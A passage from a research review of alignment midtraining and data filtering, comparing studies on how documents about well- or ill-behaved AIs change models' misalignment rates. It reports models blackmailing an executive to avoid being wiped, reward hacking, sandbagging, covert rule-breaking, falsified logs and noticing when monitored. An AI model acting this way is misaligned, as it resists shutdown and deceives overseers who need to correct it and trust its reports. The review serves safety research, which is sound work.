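That model had the highest rate of the original four before post-training, but afterwards its rate was lower than the unfiltered model's under every prompt. On held-out questions with the HHH prompt, its rate was 15 percent, compared with 31 percent for the unfiltered model.

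Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. The idea, which comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues on toxic web text, is that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, so later training can suppress it more cleanly. If this is right, it supports the second of the two claims about misaligned text, that a model handles bad behaviour worse if its training data contained none.

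Some of the team's other results don't fit well with this explanation. The safety examples in the post-training data were about other things, so there is no obvious reason why post-training would have targeted deception and power-seeking. Much of the effect also seems to have appeared before post-training began. This model's rate fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of misaligned documents stayed the same. It finished midtraining at 51 percent, while the model that was first trained on such documents in midtraining finished at 67 percent. Both were trained on the same synthetic documents in midtraining, but the first had also been trained on another 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining. It therefore had eleven times as much misaligned text but ended with a lower rate. The team found no obvious mistake in the setup and has no explanation.

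Post-training left the late-insertion models at 42 and 43 percent, above the unfiltered model, so misaligned documents don't always give post-training a useful target. This evidence is limited because these models differ from the model with the odd result in both the timing and the amount of misaligned text. A cleaner experiment would give one model all 5.5 billion tokens late and spread half a billion through another's pretraining.

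Repeating the post-training without its safety examples would also help. If those examples were suppressing a well-defined behaviour, the model with early exposure should lose most of its advantage. If it kept the advantage, ordinary conversation data would be enough to produce it, perhaps because the model had learned to distinguish the scheming AIs in its training documents from the assistant it plays. Researchers could also examine the models, which the team has released, for a more distinct internal representation of deceptive acts.

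Researchers should first train the same model again with a different random *seed*, the number that fixes the model's starting state and other random choices in training. The study's error bars, mostly one or two points wide, cover only the wording of the prompts, not how much two runs on the same data would differ. The effect of the aligned documents is so large, and appears at so many insertion points, that it is unlikely to be a fluke, but the reversal after post-training appears in only one model.

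Developers can't yet assume that misaligned documents are harmless. The same kind of text was associated with a lower final rate of misalignment when it appeared throughout training and a higher one when it appeared late in training, where developers now put much of their selected text.

### Late documents fade more

Aligned documents also had their strongest immediate effect when they came last. Training on half a billion tokens of them after midtraining lowered the base model's misalignment rate to 1 percent, while a model that saw eleven times as many from the start had a rate of 9 percent. Post-training then undid part of the gain. Under the "AI assistant" prompt, the rate rose from 1 to 14 percent for the model that saw the documents late and from 9 to 12 percent for the model that saw them throughout training.

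The final rates are close enough that late insertion looks like the better choice. It costs far less, and a developer can apply it to an existing base model and try again if the documents turn out badly. But the comparison used only one fairly light round of post-training, so it doesn't show whether heavier post-training would keep raising the late model's rate. If it would, inserting documents throughout the run may be worth the extra cost.

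### Filtering as well as adding

Tice and colleagues found that removing AI discourse and then adding aligned documents was little better than adding the documents alone. Before post-training, the model made misaligned choices 4 percent of the time with the combination and 9 percent with the documents alone. After post-training, under the HHH prompt, the figures were 7 and 9 percent. When the documents were added after midtraining, the unfiltered model did slightly better, at 9 percent against 12 percent for the filtered one.

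This weakens the claim that any misaligned text teaches misbehaviour. When a model had enough examples of AIs behaving well, also including the web's usual stories of villainous AIs and warnings about AI made a difference of three points or less after post-training. The team concludes that filtering on this scale isn't worth the effort or the risk of losing useful text. That seems right for a filter this blunt, but it doesn't rule out removing a small amount of especially harmful material, which the team thinks may be necessary. One example it gives is detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

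### Fine-tuning the finished models

The team also tested whether the effects persist after *benign fine-tuning*, further training on harmless data, which can weaken a model's safety training. They trained the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. No model drifted far back towards its earlier rate, although Ji and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining.

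Tice and colleagues take this as evidence that the documents change a model robustly. But the models without aligned documents were just as stable, so the result is only weak evidence in favour of the documents in particular. The model with aligned documents throughout also had almost no room to drift, because its rates before and after post-training were nearly the same.

Training on millions of documents about admirable AIs did not reliably protect models against fine-tuning on a small set of bad answers in the assistant's own voice. The team fine-tuned its four main models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which cause emergent misalignment. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model trained on aligned documents recommended "absolute censorship" when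 asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, several of the same researchers (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tried documents with a different message. They invented a new token and wrote documents explaining that AIs may misbehave in the context it marks but behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on harmful advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. The rate of broad misalignment was 17 percent, compared with 41 percent in the comparison model. So text about AI can limit emergent misalignment when it explains how to interpret the bad examples. However, the method did not work reliably on a smaller model or a larger one, and it was no better than *inoculation prompting*, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompt and needs no special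 documents.

### The cost in ability

Aligned documents lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points. The unfiltered model averaged 49 percent, the model with aligned documents throughout 45 percent, and the late versions 47 percent. Scores on some tests fell further. With aligned documents throughout, the score on easy science questions fell from 85 to 74 percent, and the score on physical common sense from 66 to 55 percent.

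The message of the documents probably did not cause the lower scores, because misaligned documents throughout training gave a similar average of 46 percent. The cause may be the quantity of formulaic text or the changed order of the data. Other researchers may also have tuned the underlying web text to do well on several of these tests, so that almost any addition would lower the scores. With one run per model, some of the difference could be noise. Filtering lowered the scores by only one point, but the tests measured general ability, not knowledge about AI, the subject the filter had removed.

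### Why adding text beat removing it

Adding aligned text worked better than removing AI discourse, but the two treatments were very different. The added documents covered the situations in the test thousands of times. For the filter, the team removed all text about AI, good and bad, and replaced it with random web pages. Nobody has yet tried removing only the misaligned text, which is what most people who propose filtering have in mind. Such a filter might do better than 31 percent because the model would still see good examples, or worse because natural good examples are rare. The team found few when it labelled documents by hand.

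Tice and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the models knew. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations, so it probably didn't know why a tempting action would be wrong. The aligned documents often show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it. In one science-fiction passage, an AI that has escaped human control works through simulations of conquest before deciding against it. The most successful model, which was trained on these documents, therefore learned a good deal about misbehaviour along with reasons for refusing it.

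This fits the claim that a model needs to know about bad behaviour, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the documents supplied both good examples and knowledge of the alternatives. Separating the two would require another model, trained on documents that show AIs acting well without mentioning what else they might have done. If that model also scored 9 percent, the good examples would be enough. If it scored closer to the filtered model's 31 percent, discussing the bad option would matter a great deal.

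A more mundane explanation is that the documents resembled the test. The held-out questions came from a different source, but they covered the same kinds of risk in the same format, and the same model wrote them. In the published examples, the aligned action is very often to report something to human overseers, and the documents praise AIs for doing this. A model could do well on the test by learning just that habit, which is good but narrower than alignment.

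Another of the team's experiments lends this some support. They rewrote 5,219 public-domain stories to include admirable AIs, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a steadfast AI companion. The stories came to about 880 million tokens. The aligned documents that the team usually added in midtraining came to only half a billion, but they described the right decision in detail and worked much better. The team thinks that fiction may devote too many words to plot and scenery, or that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't apply what it learns from such stories to a question about sabotaging its successor.

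Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how far lessons of this kind generalise, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. They wrote documents about dispatchers who choose which trading ship to send on a voyage. They trained some models on documents in which the dispatchers follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents in which the dispatchers maximise profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. In later tests where the motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, so the documents had determined which motive it followed.

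The researchers could overturn the effect by changing 2 percent of the examples. When they replaced 164 examples with ones in which the dispatcher put profit above the charter, the rate fell from 90 to 13 percent, despite 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on examples that involved only five of the charter's seven rules. In the largest model, the documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19 to 53 percent. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced stories of dispatchers applying those two rules with general descriptions of the rules.

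Both results suggest limits to what Tice and colleagues found. Their documents worked through specific decisions, which seems to be the effective approach, but nobody can write out every decision a future system will face. Little in their post-training data conflicted with the documents, but real post-training sometimes rewards the wrong thing by accident. In the shipping experiment, a small number of contrary examples was enough to counteract the documents.

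Baines and colleagues also found that asking a model questions can fail to reveal a change in its behaviour. In conversation, the charter model whose behaviour had flipped knew the rules about as well as the one that still followed the charter, and was about as likely to say that it preferred the rules to profit. The two-choice questions that separated the four original models are more like that conversation than like choosing a ship. A model that picks the honest answer 91 percent of the time might behave quite differently with real tools and a task to finish. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* takes up this concern.

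## Whether the effect reaches larger models and agents

In March 2026 OpenAI repeated part of the experiment by Tice and colleagues on a model the size of o4-mini, its 2025 reasoning model. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, a skill that developers train with a lot of reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues had left out that stage of training.

OpenAI made three versions of the model from the same pretrained starting point. One trained only on 230,000 of the documents in which AIs behave well, about 340 million tokens. Another trained only on the same number of documents in which AIs behave badly, and the third skipped this step. In one of the aligned documents, an AI monitor called Astra reviews code proposed by another AI and chooses to be open about what it finds. In one of the misaligned documents, a similar monitor says nothing about a security flaw.

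All three versions then had the same reasoning training, first on supervised examples and then through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The finished models scored about equally well on science and programming tests.

### From multiple-choice questions to agent tasks

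On the original multiple-choice questions, the model with aligned documents did best of the three and the one with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three models scored much higher. The gaps shrank again on the questions drawn from a textbook, which are slightly less closely related to the documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the effect of the misaligned documents tends to disappear after reasoning training, but this does not fit well with the clear difference the summary reports on these questions.

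The order mostly did not hold in the second group, seven tests of behaviour in conversation. One used real ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had selected because they tend to draw out deception. Another gave the model a chance to remove safety checks that stood in the way of its objective. The models with aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven tests. The model with aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one with misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs in fields such as health and law. Both matched or beat the model with no documents on every test, and they beat it substantially on those same two.

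The last set of tests ran the models as *agents*, which work through a task over many steps, usually with tools. Some, from the evaluation group Apollo Research, checked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. Others used coding problems that are impossible as stated, so a model can pass only by cheating. The model trained with aligned documents behaved best on tests of colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, and worst on one about verifying long documents. Averaged over all the agent tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

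This result counts against the claim that any misaligned text teaches misbehaviour. One model trained on about 340 million tokens of misaligned documents, with no warning label and no safety training afterwards. On average it behaved no worse as an agent than the model that skipped them, and in conversation it did as well or better. But OpenAI ran each version only once, so the results on individual tests may be partly noise. The comparison model also had less training, because nothing replaced the documents it skipped. A fourth version, trained on the same amount of unrelated text, would have shown whether the subject of the documents mattered.

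### Why bad examples might help

OpenAI's tentative explanation is *salience*. Both sets of documents are about how an AI can go wrong, so both may make such failures more prominent to the model and help it learn good tendencies faster during reinforcement learning. This would explain why documents with opposite endings had similar effects. Tice and colleagues offered a similar explanation for a similar result in their study.

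It is less clear where the good tendencies came from, because the reinforcement learning rewarded performance on reasoning tasks, not kindness or honesty. Scores still improved during that stage on every conversation test except blackmail, so something in it was helping. OpenAI also raises the possibility that the documents made the models better at noticing when they were being tested. Many of the documents describe AIs in such situations. If so, the improvement might not extend to ordinary use, and OpenAI did not measure it.

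Cameron Tice read the results more favourably. He pointed out that the differences on multiple-choice questions had persisted after heavy reinforcement learning, that the documents had not made the models less capable, and that alignment had improved on some of the agent tests closest to the documents' subject matter. He accepted that because alignment had not improved consistently across the agent tests, there was some evidence that descriptions generalise poorly to agent tasks. He added that his team had put the documents together in about three days to answer a narrow question, and that better ones could do much more.

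Tice also agreed that most of the effect seemed to come from salience rather than from giving the model a good character to play. This is a considerable concession because the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis predicts that stories about bad AIs produce a worse assistant than stories about good ones, and on most of OpenAI's tests they did not.

### Constitution documents and blackmail

Anthropic wrote its documents differently and reported a much larger effect on agents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to fix a failure it had found in its Claude 4 models. In the best-known test, a model with access to a company's email learns that the company plans to wipe it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to expose the affair.

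The team traced the problem to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversation without tools. The researchers think that, in an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. On a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That fits the self-fulfilling hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that safety training attached good behaviour to the name Claude, so a different name would weaken that behaviour regardless of the pretraining text about AI.

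To change those expectations, Anthropic generated documents such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's long statement of how Claude should think and behave. It also generated fiction about AIs that act as the constitution recommends. Some documents criticized the constitution, for variety, but the instructions for writing them ruled out any example of a model acting against it, because Claude might learn that it behaves this way. So Anthropic roughly follows the first claim when it writes new training text, but it did not remove any existing text from pretraining for these experiments.

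The researchers trained a base model on the documents and then on a small, general set of conversations. With the best mixture, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The rate was still falling when the constitution documents reached 350 million tokens. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many just showed an AI handling a difficult conversation well. Adding about 12,000 stories that narrated the character's reasoning and feelings cut misbehaviour rates by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

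Fiction helped much less in Tice and colleagues' experiments, but their model was far smaller, and Anthropic's stories explained the AI's reasons for its choices. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what makes the stories work, and think any set of stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

### Training on near-copies of the test

Before trying documents, the team trained the model on situations like those in the tests. They generated scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, then kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted using it. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

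| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The near-copies in the second row hardly helped, although they all showed the right action. The larger gain came when the assistant explained its choice. In the last row, the assistant helps a user think through an ethical problem, such as whether to let automated defences on a power grid act with less human approval, and faces no temptation itself. The quality of those answers was crucial. The rate was 19 percent when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

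Two of these training sets reached about 1 percent, but their results differed on Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for misbehaviour in a much wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best there on overall misbehaviour, while training on near-copies of the tests did not improve held-out audit measures.

A developer cares about the blackmail scenario because it represents many other situations that nobody has thought to test. Training on near-copies can teach the model what to do when a scenario combines a goal, a threat and a tempting shortcut, without changing how it behaves elsewhere. The score then improves while the wider problem remains, and the developer has lost one way to detect it. The advice data is very unlikely to improve the score in this way because its scenarios look so different from the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies,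 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The documents closely match the multiple-choice test that Tice and colleagues used. This is a milder version of the same problem, and it may be why OpenAI found the clearest differences on that test.

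### Is this pretraining?

Some readers welcomed Anthropic's work as proof that alignment pretraining had reached a commercial model. Others objected that the documents were added after pretraining had finished. A defender replied that the procedure was the same, next-token prediction on documents before any reinforcement learning, and that the result was stronger because so few documents had worked so late in training. Under this report's definitions, the procedure is midtraining, so the experiments don't directly test filtering pretraining data or whether the effect would have lasted longer if the documents had been added earlier.

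Geodesic Research, the British nonprofit where Tice works, has largely given up full pretraining runs, partly because frontier developers told it that changes to midtraining are easier to adopt.

A more important dispute is about the later training. Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model reinforcement learning in environments about harmlessness, and the advantage from the documents persisted. But that training pushes the model in the same direction as the documents. Critics pointed out that the experiment had no reinforcement learning for helpfulness or ability, which is more likely to teach a model to cut corners. Geodesic Research makes a similar complaint and adds that Anthropic gave too little detail to replicate the work. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage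 it.

### Open tests of the same idea

Cho, Tice and colleagues tested *constitutional midtraining* on a base model with 120 billion parameters. They extracted 40 values from Anthropic's constitution and generated 394 million tokens of documents about them, which they mixed evenly with ordinary pretraining text. They trained four versions of the model, varying the order of the values and whether the documents included explicit reasoning. They also trained a control model on ordinary text only.

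The team tested every model after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on mathematics problems. The models trained with constitution documents blackmailed less often than the control at each stage, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points respectively. They also did better at every stage on questions about AI safety. Fine-tuning made all the models, including the control, more prone to blackmail.

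Other gains disappeared after fine-tuning. Right after midtraining, the models trained on constitution documents were better at holding their position under pressure from a user and at resolving conflicts between values. Neither the order of the documents nor the explicit reasoning made much lasting difference, which is at odds with Anthropic's emphasis on reasons. The team suspects its added reasoning may have been too imprecise to matter. Its post-training was also small by commercial standards and included no reinforcement learning.

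In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) asked a slightly different question, whether documents can change what a model learns from later examples. A model spec is a developer's statement of how its model should behave. The researchers wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences, one by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. The model trained on the affordability spec went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

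They then applied the method to agents that discover they may be replaced. Their spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the models on documents about the spec, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that followed it and included written reasoning.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
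| Example conversations only | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then the same conversations | 5% | 7% |

These misbehaviour rates are averaged over the agent tests. The documents clearly lowered them, although the conversations had already produced most of the reduction for Qwen3. With up to 80,000 conversations, Qwen3's rate came close to zero without any documents. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the method might add little to very heavy reasoning training, though the test had become too easy to show whether it does.

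In a further comparison, Qwen2.5 misused its safety rules to justify a harmful action 20 percent of the time when its spec contained only rules. Explaining the values behind the rules reduced this to 2 percent, while adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12 percent.

Baines and colleagues independently reproduced much of this. On Qwen2.5, they measured misbehaviour rates of 6 percent with spec documents and 44 percent without. When they reversed the assistant's behaviour in 2 percent of the conversations, the rates rose to 31 and 65 percent. At 20 percent, the model with documents misbehaved as often as the original model. Qwen3 didn't reach that point until 80 percent of the conversations were reversed. The documents therefore gave limited protection against bad examples in the assistant's own voice.

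Their results with cheese were weaker. To separate the effect of the documents on their own from their effect on what the model learned from the examples, they calculated

I = T(D, E) − T(no D, E) − T(D, no E) + T(no D, no E).

T is the strength of the trait, D the documents and E the cheese examples. If documents and examples each add a fixed amount, I is zero. A positive value means that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples. Across six models and two traits, seven of the twelve values were positive, one only marginally, and the other five showed no clear effect. Llama, for instance, scored +0.16 for the American trait and −0.04 for affordability. In three of the models, the documents about America had a stronger effect without the cheese examples than with them.

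### When later training pulls the other way

The shipping experiments by Baines and colleagues show that the effect can depend heavily on the type of post-training. Documents about the charter of fair rules increased compliance by 34 percent in a model with 26 billion parameters when post-training used supervised examples, but by 8 percent when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Both methods used the same tasks, in which the charter and the profit motive always favoured the same choice. In a version with written reasoning, models sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the cheaper crew.

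The team saw a related effect with an invented programming language, where training on some rules weakened the model's use of others. After midtraining and general instruction training, the largest model applied four of the language's rules in 75 percent of tests. Fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, most of them programs that used only the other rules, lowered this to 50 percent.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to prepare a model for training that rewards bad behaviour outright. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on about 200 million tokens of documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model appeared to accept this view and defended it in debates and under hostile prompts. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests that it could pass by cheating.

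Documents that presented cheating as harmless made the models more misaligned in other ways, although they were meant to let a model learn to cheat without this happening. On a scale from 0 to 1, misalignment across a range of other tests was between 0.37 and 0.55 in the runs with documents, and between 0.25 and 0.36 in those without. The models with documents also learned to cheat faster. Inoculation prompting, which gave much the same reassurance in the prompt during training, did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

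This result is some of the best evidence for the first claim, since the documents described a bad behaviour in a reassuring context and seem to have made its consequences worse. But the documents presented the behaviour with approval, so the result does not show the effect of documents that present it as wrong. In another test, Jose and Stastny linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances that it had no previous connection to, and the models that learned to cheat adopted those stances. They conclude that documents can create a new association much more easily than they can override an old one, such as the association between cheating and being a bad character.

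The method can be hard to get working even when post-training supports it. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash a list of good traits, first through documents and then through example conversations. The conversations improved results on all four safety tests, two of which involved agents. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the gain from the conversations. But the team spent weeks getting no benefit from documents, which often damaged the model's abilities. Early versions of the model could list the traits but didn't reliably show them. Many of the documents also had the same plot, in which somebody criticises Gemini and then realises Gemini was right, and the researchers suspect that this made the lesson less clear.

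### Explaining the conflicting results

| Study | What the documents describe | Later training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Various AIs choosing well or badly | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, no safety training | No average difference on agent tasks |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and well-behaved AIs | General conversations | Blackmail down from 65% to 19% |
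| Cho and colleagues | Values from Claude's constitution | Supervised fine-tuning, then mathematics | Blackmail down about 18 points |
| Li and colleagues | A spec and the reasons for it | Conversations that follow the spec | Agent misbehaviour down to 5% and 7% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's good traits | Conversations that show the traits | Gains on most of four safety tests |
| Jose and Stastny | Reward hacking as acceptable | Reinforcement learning that rewards cheating | More misalignment |

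Part of the conflict comes from how the companies classify their tests. OpenAI counted its blackmail scenario as a conversation test, while Anthropic treats the scenario it was derived from as a test of agents. OpenAI's aligned documents did reduce blackmail, which is consistent with Anthropic's result. OpenAI found no overall benefit in covert rule-breaking and cheating at code, but Anthropic's headline figure doesn't measure those behaviors. Blackmail is also unusually dramatic, so stories about AI may influence a model more in that scenario than when a program fails its tests.

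Later training most likely explains the rest. The largest gains came where post-training supported the documents or at least did not work against them. Gains were smaller or absent where reinforcement learning rewarded only results. When Baines and colleagues changed the type of post-training but kept the documents the same, the effect shrank.

The content of the documents probably matters too. OpenAI's came from a dataset built around particular decisions, while Anthropic's gave a fuller picture of a character and its reasons. The documents don't seem to need to name the model, because Cho and colleagues wrote about many kinds of AI system and still reduced blackmail. Quantity is a weaker explanation for the disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic, since both used roughly 300 million tokens or more. The stage of training can't explain it, because both added their documents after pretraining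 and before reinforcement learning.

Model size alone does not explain the differing results. The documents had no effect on the smallest model that Baines and colleagues tried, with 4 billion parameters, and affected their largest model more than their middle-sized one. But Li and colleagues found large effects at 32 billion parameters, and the method that O'Brien and colleagues developed at 120 billion did not work reliably at 30 billion or 550 billion.

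Even the successes might be explained by salience, meaning that the documents helped by making the subject prominent, whatever they said about it. Neither Anthropic nor Cho and colleagues trained a comparison model on documents about AIs that violate the constitution. If such documents also reduced blackmail, the benefit would come from salience, and developers would have less reason to worry about misaligned descriptions in their data. A researcher could test this by training one base model on Anthropic's kind of document, another on the kind OpenAI used, and a third on a misaligned version of each in turn, then giving all three the same reinforcement learning. Geodesic Research has begun part of this work by reproducing several alignment methods on large open models, then giving those models the kind of agent training that commercial developers use.

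## What data filters miss and what they take away

To remove misaligned text, a developer first has to find it among hundreds of billions of tokens. The word list that Tice and colleagues used flagged more than 9 percent of their pretraining data, much of it harmless. More careful filters remove less. A model can also still learn a behaviour after a filter has removed every example of it that a reader would recognise.

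### How developers build a filter

A word list takes the least compute because it needs only a text search, but it can't distinguish a plan for deceiving an operator from a warning about one. A *classifier* is a small model, trained on labelled documents, that estimates the probability that a new document is unwanted. The developer chooses a threshold and discards documents that score above it. A *model judge* is a large language model that reads each document and flags unwanted text according to written instructions. It handles context best but takes the most compute.

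In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined a word list with a classifier to remove text on biology that might help someone build a weapon. They used Llama 3.3 70B to build a list of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers. About 92 percent of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. The rest could go on to a classifier trained on about 198,000 documents. The expert-labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, so the team had a model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other kinds of text.

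Even when the classifier checked every flagged document, the filter used less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model. A judge reading everything would have been far more expensive. Reading N tokens with a model of P parameters takes about 2PN operations, so for Llama 3.3 70B and the full 550 billion tokens the cost is

2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²² operations.

Training the team's 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.1 × 10²² floating-point operations. Judges use a smaller share of the compute when the model being trained is much larger, but a first stage that needs little compute still saves a lot.

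A word list can pick out virology text because terms like "phlebovirus" rarely appear in writing on other subjects. Misaligned text is harder to pick out. Text in which an AI hides its goals from its makers uses ordinary words, and many of them, such as "goals", also appear in football reports and other harmless text.

### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe a filter's errors. *Recall* is the share of the unwanted text that it removes, and *precision* is the share of the removed text that really was unwanted:

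recall = unwanted text removed / all unwanted text

precision = unwanted text removed / all text removed

Suppose that 0.2 percent of a 500-billion-token corpus, or a billion tokens, is misaligned text. A filter with 95 percent recall removes 950 million of those tokens and leaves 50 million, which is more than 300 novels' worth. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless text, it discards another 5 billion tokens, so only 16 percent of what it removes is misaligned (its precision). The table uses invented numbers, as this example does, to compare this filter with a more lenient one and a stricter one.

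| Recall | Harmless text wrongly flagged | Misaligned tokens left | Harmless tokens lost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 200 million | 0.5 billion | 62% |
| 95% | 1% | 50 million | 5 billion | 16% |
| 99% | 10% | 10 million | 50 billion | 2% |

Precision is low because harmless text is much more common than misaligned text. If a filter wrongly flags 1 percent of 499 billion harmless tokens, that is about 5 billion tokens, or about five times the number of misaligned tokens in the data.

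Real filters show the same trade-off. O'Brien and colleagues' word list had 98 percent recall and 44 percent precision in a test that included web pages. It flagged 8.42 percent of documents in the actual pretraining data. When the team also required the classifier to give a document a probability of at least 50 percent, the share fell to 0.94 percent, about one in nine of those flagged. Lowering that threshold to about 1 percent raised the share of midtraining documents removed from 2.02 to 4.96 percent.

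The leftover 50 million tokens would probably matter very little by volume. Tice and colleagues added 5.5 billion tokens of misaligned documents, over a hundred times as much, and the base model's rate of misaligned choices rose by only six points. The greater worry is that a filter's misses aren't a random sample. It will catch text about murderous robots but may overlook text about an assistant that quietly does a bad job. If 4 percent of the misaligned text were about subtle sabotage, a filter could miss all of it, catch 99 percent of everything else and still have 95 percent recall. In the artificial-language experiment by Askin and colleagues, pretraining exposure made a difference only for the hard task. If that holds for real misbehaviour, filters may be worst at finding the examples most worth removing.

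### Filtering by forecast

Some training examples look acceptable one at a time but still change a model for the worse. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before training, whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a specific failure, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To test forecasts against actual results, they fine-tuned 17 models on a collection of 32 small datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure with multiple-choice questions.

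Their forecaster combines four numbers. The first two measure how consistently the data pushes towards the failure in question and how strongly it pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind. An AI auditor gathers evidence for both by sampling and searching the dataset. The other two measure how often that failure appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already shows it. Given one case in which a failure emerged and one in which it did not, the forecaster ranked the two correctly about 80 percent of the time. Leading language models asked for a forecast directly ranked them correctly between 48 and 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

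The team turns this into a filter by running it in a loop. In each round, the system summarises the patterns in the dataset, forecasts the risk of each failure and flags any risk above the level expected from harmless data. A classifier then uses the forecast to check each example and removes those that show a flagged behaviour. The loop ends when no risk exceeds its expected level.

The forecasts did help a classifier find bad examples. The researchers mixed 500 harmless answers with 250 sycophantic pieces of business advice and 250 cases of *sandbagging*, meaning deliberately poor answers to coding questions. Without a forecast, the classifier caught 2 percent of the sandbagging. More neutral instructions raised this to 9 percent, and the forecast raised it to 21 percent, which still left nearly four-fifths undetected.

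The next test used 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public fine-tuning set, all of which had already passed OpenAI's content moderation. The forecast-based filter removed 244 of them and an ordinary classifier removed 109. For comparison, the team also removed conversations at random, half of them in one run and 244 in another. The table shows how much fine-tuning then raised the share of misaligned answers, in percentage points averaged over 15 failures, with decreases counted as zero.

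| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filter | 244 removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

The forecast-based filter also did at least as well as the ordinary classifier on all four models where the team compared them. But for GPT-4.1, deleting conversations at random worked better than choosing them carefully, and random deletion doubled misalignment in the smallest model for no obvious reason. Some of these differences may therefore be chance variation between training runs. Only the reduction on the smallest model is clearly larger than the half-point shift that Chen and colleagues consider too small to matter.

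An automated audit found no clear benefit from filtering either. A model held long conversations with each version of GPT-4.1, and a judge scored how concerning GPT-4.1's behaviour was from 1 to 10. The original model scored 2.82. Fine-tuning raised this to 2.95 without filtering, 2.94 with the classifier, 2.91 with the forecast-based filter and 3.04 with half the data removed at random. The team could not distinguish the forecast-based filter from no filtering.

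These conversations contained little misalignment to remove. When the researchers made a tenth of the data sycophantic business advice, their filter cut the added misalignment by 26 percent on the smallest model and 59 percent on Nemotron. That is a worthwhile gain, but much of the effect remained, even though classifiers find this kind of bad example fairly easily.

### When removing the bad examples changes little

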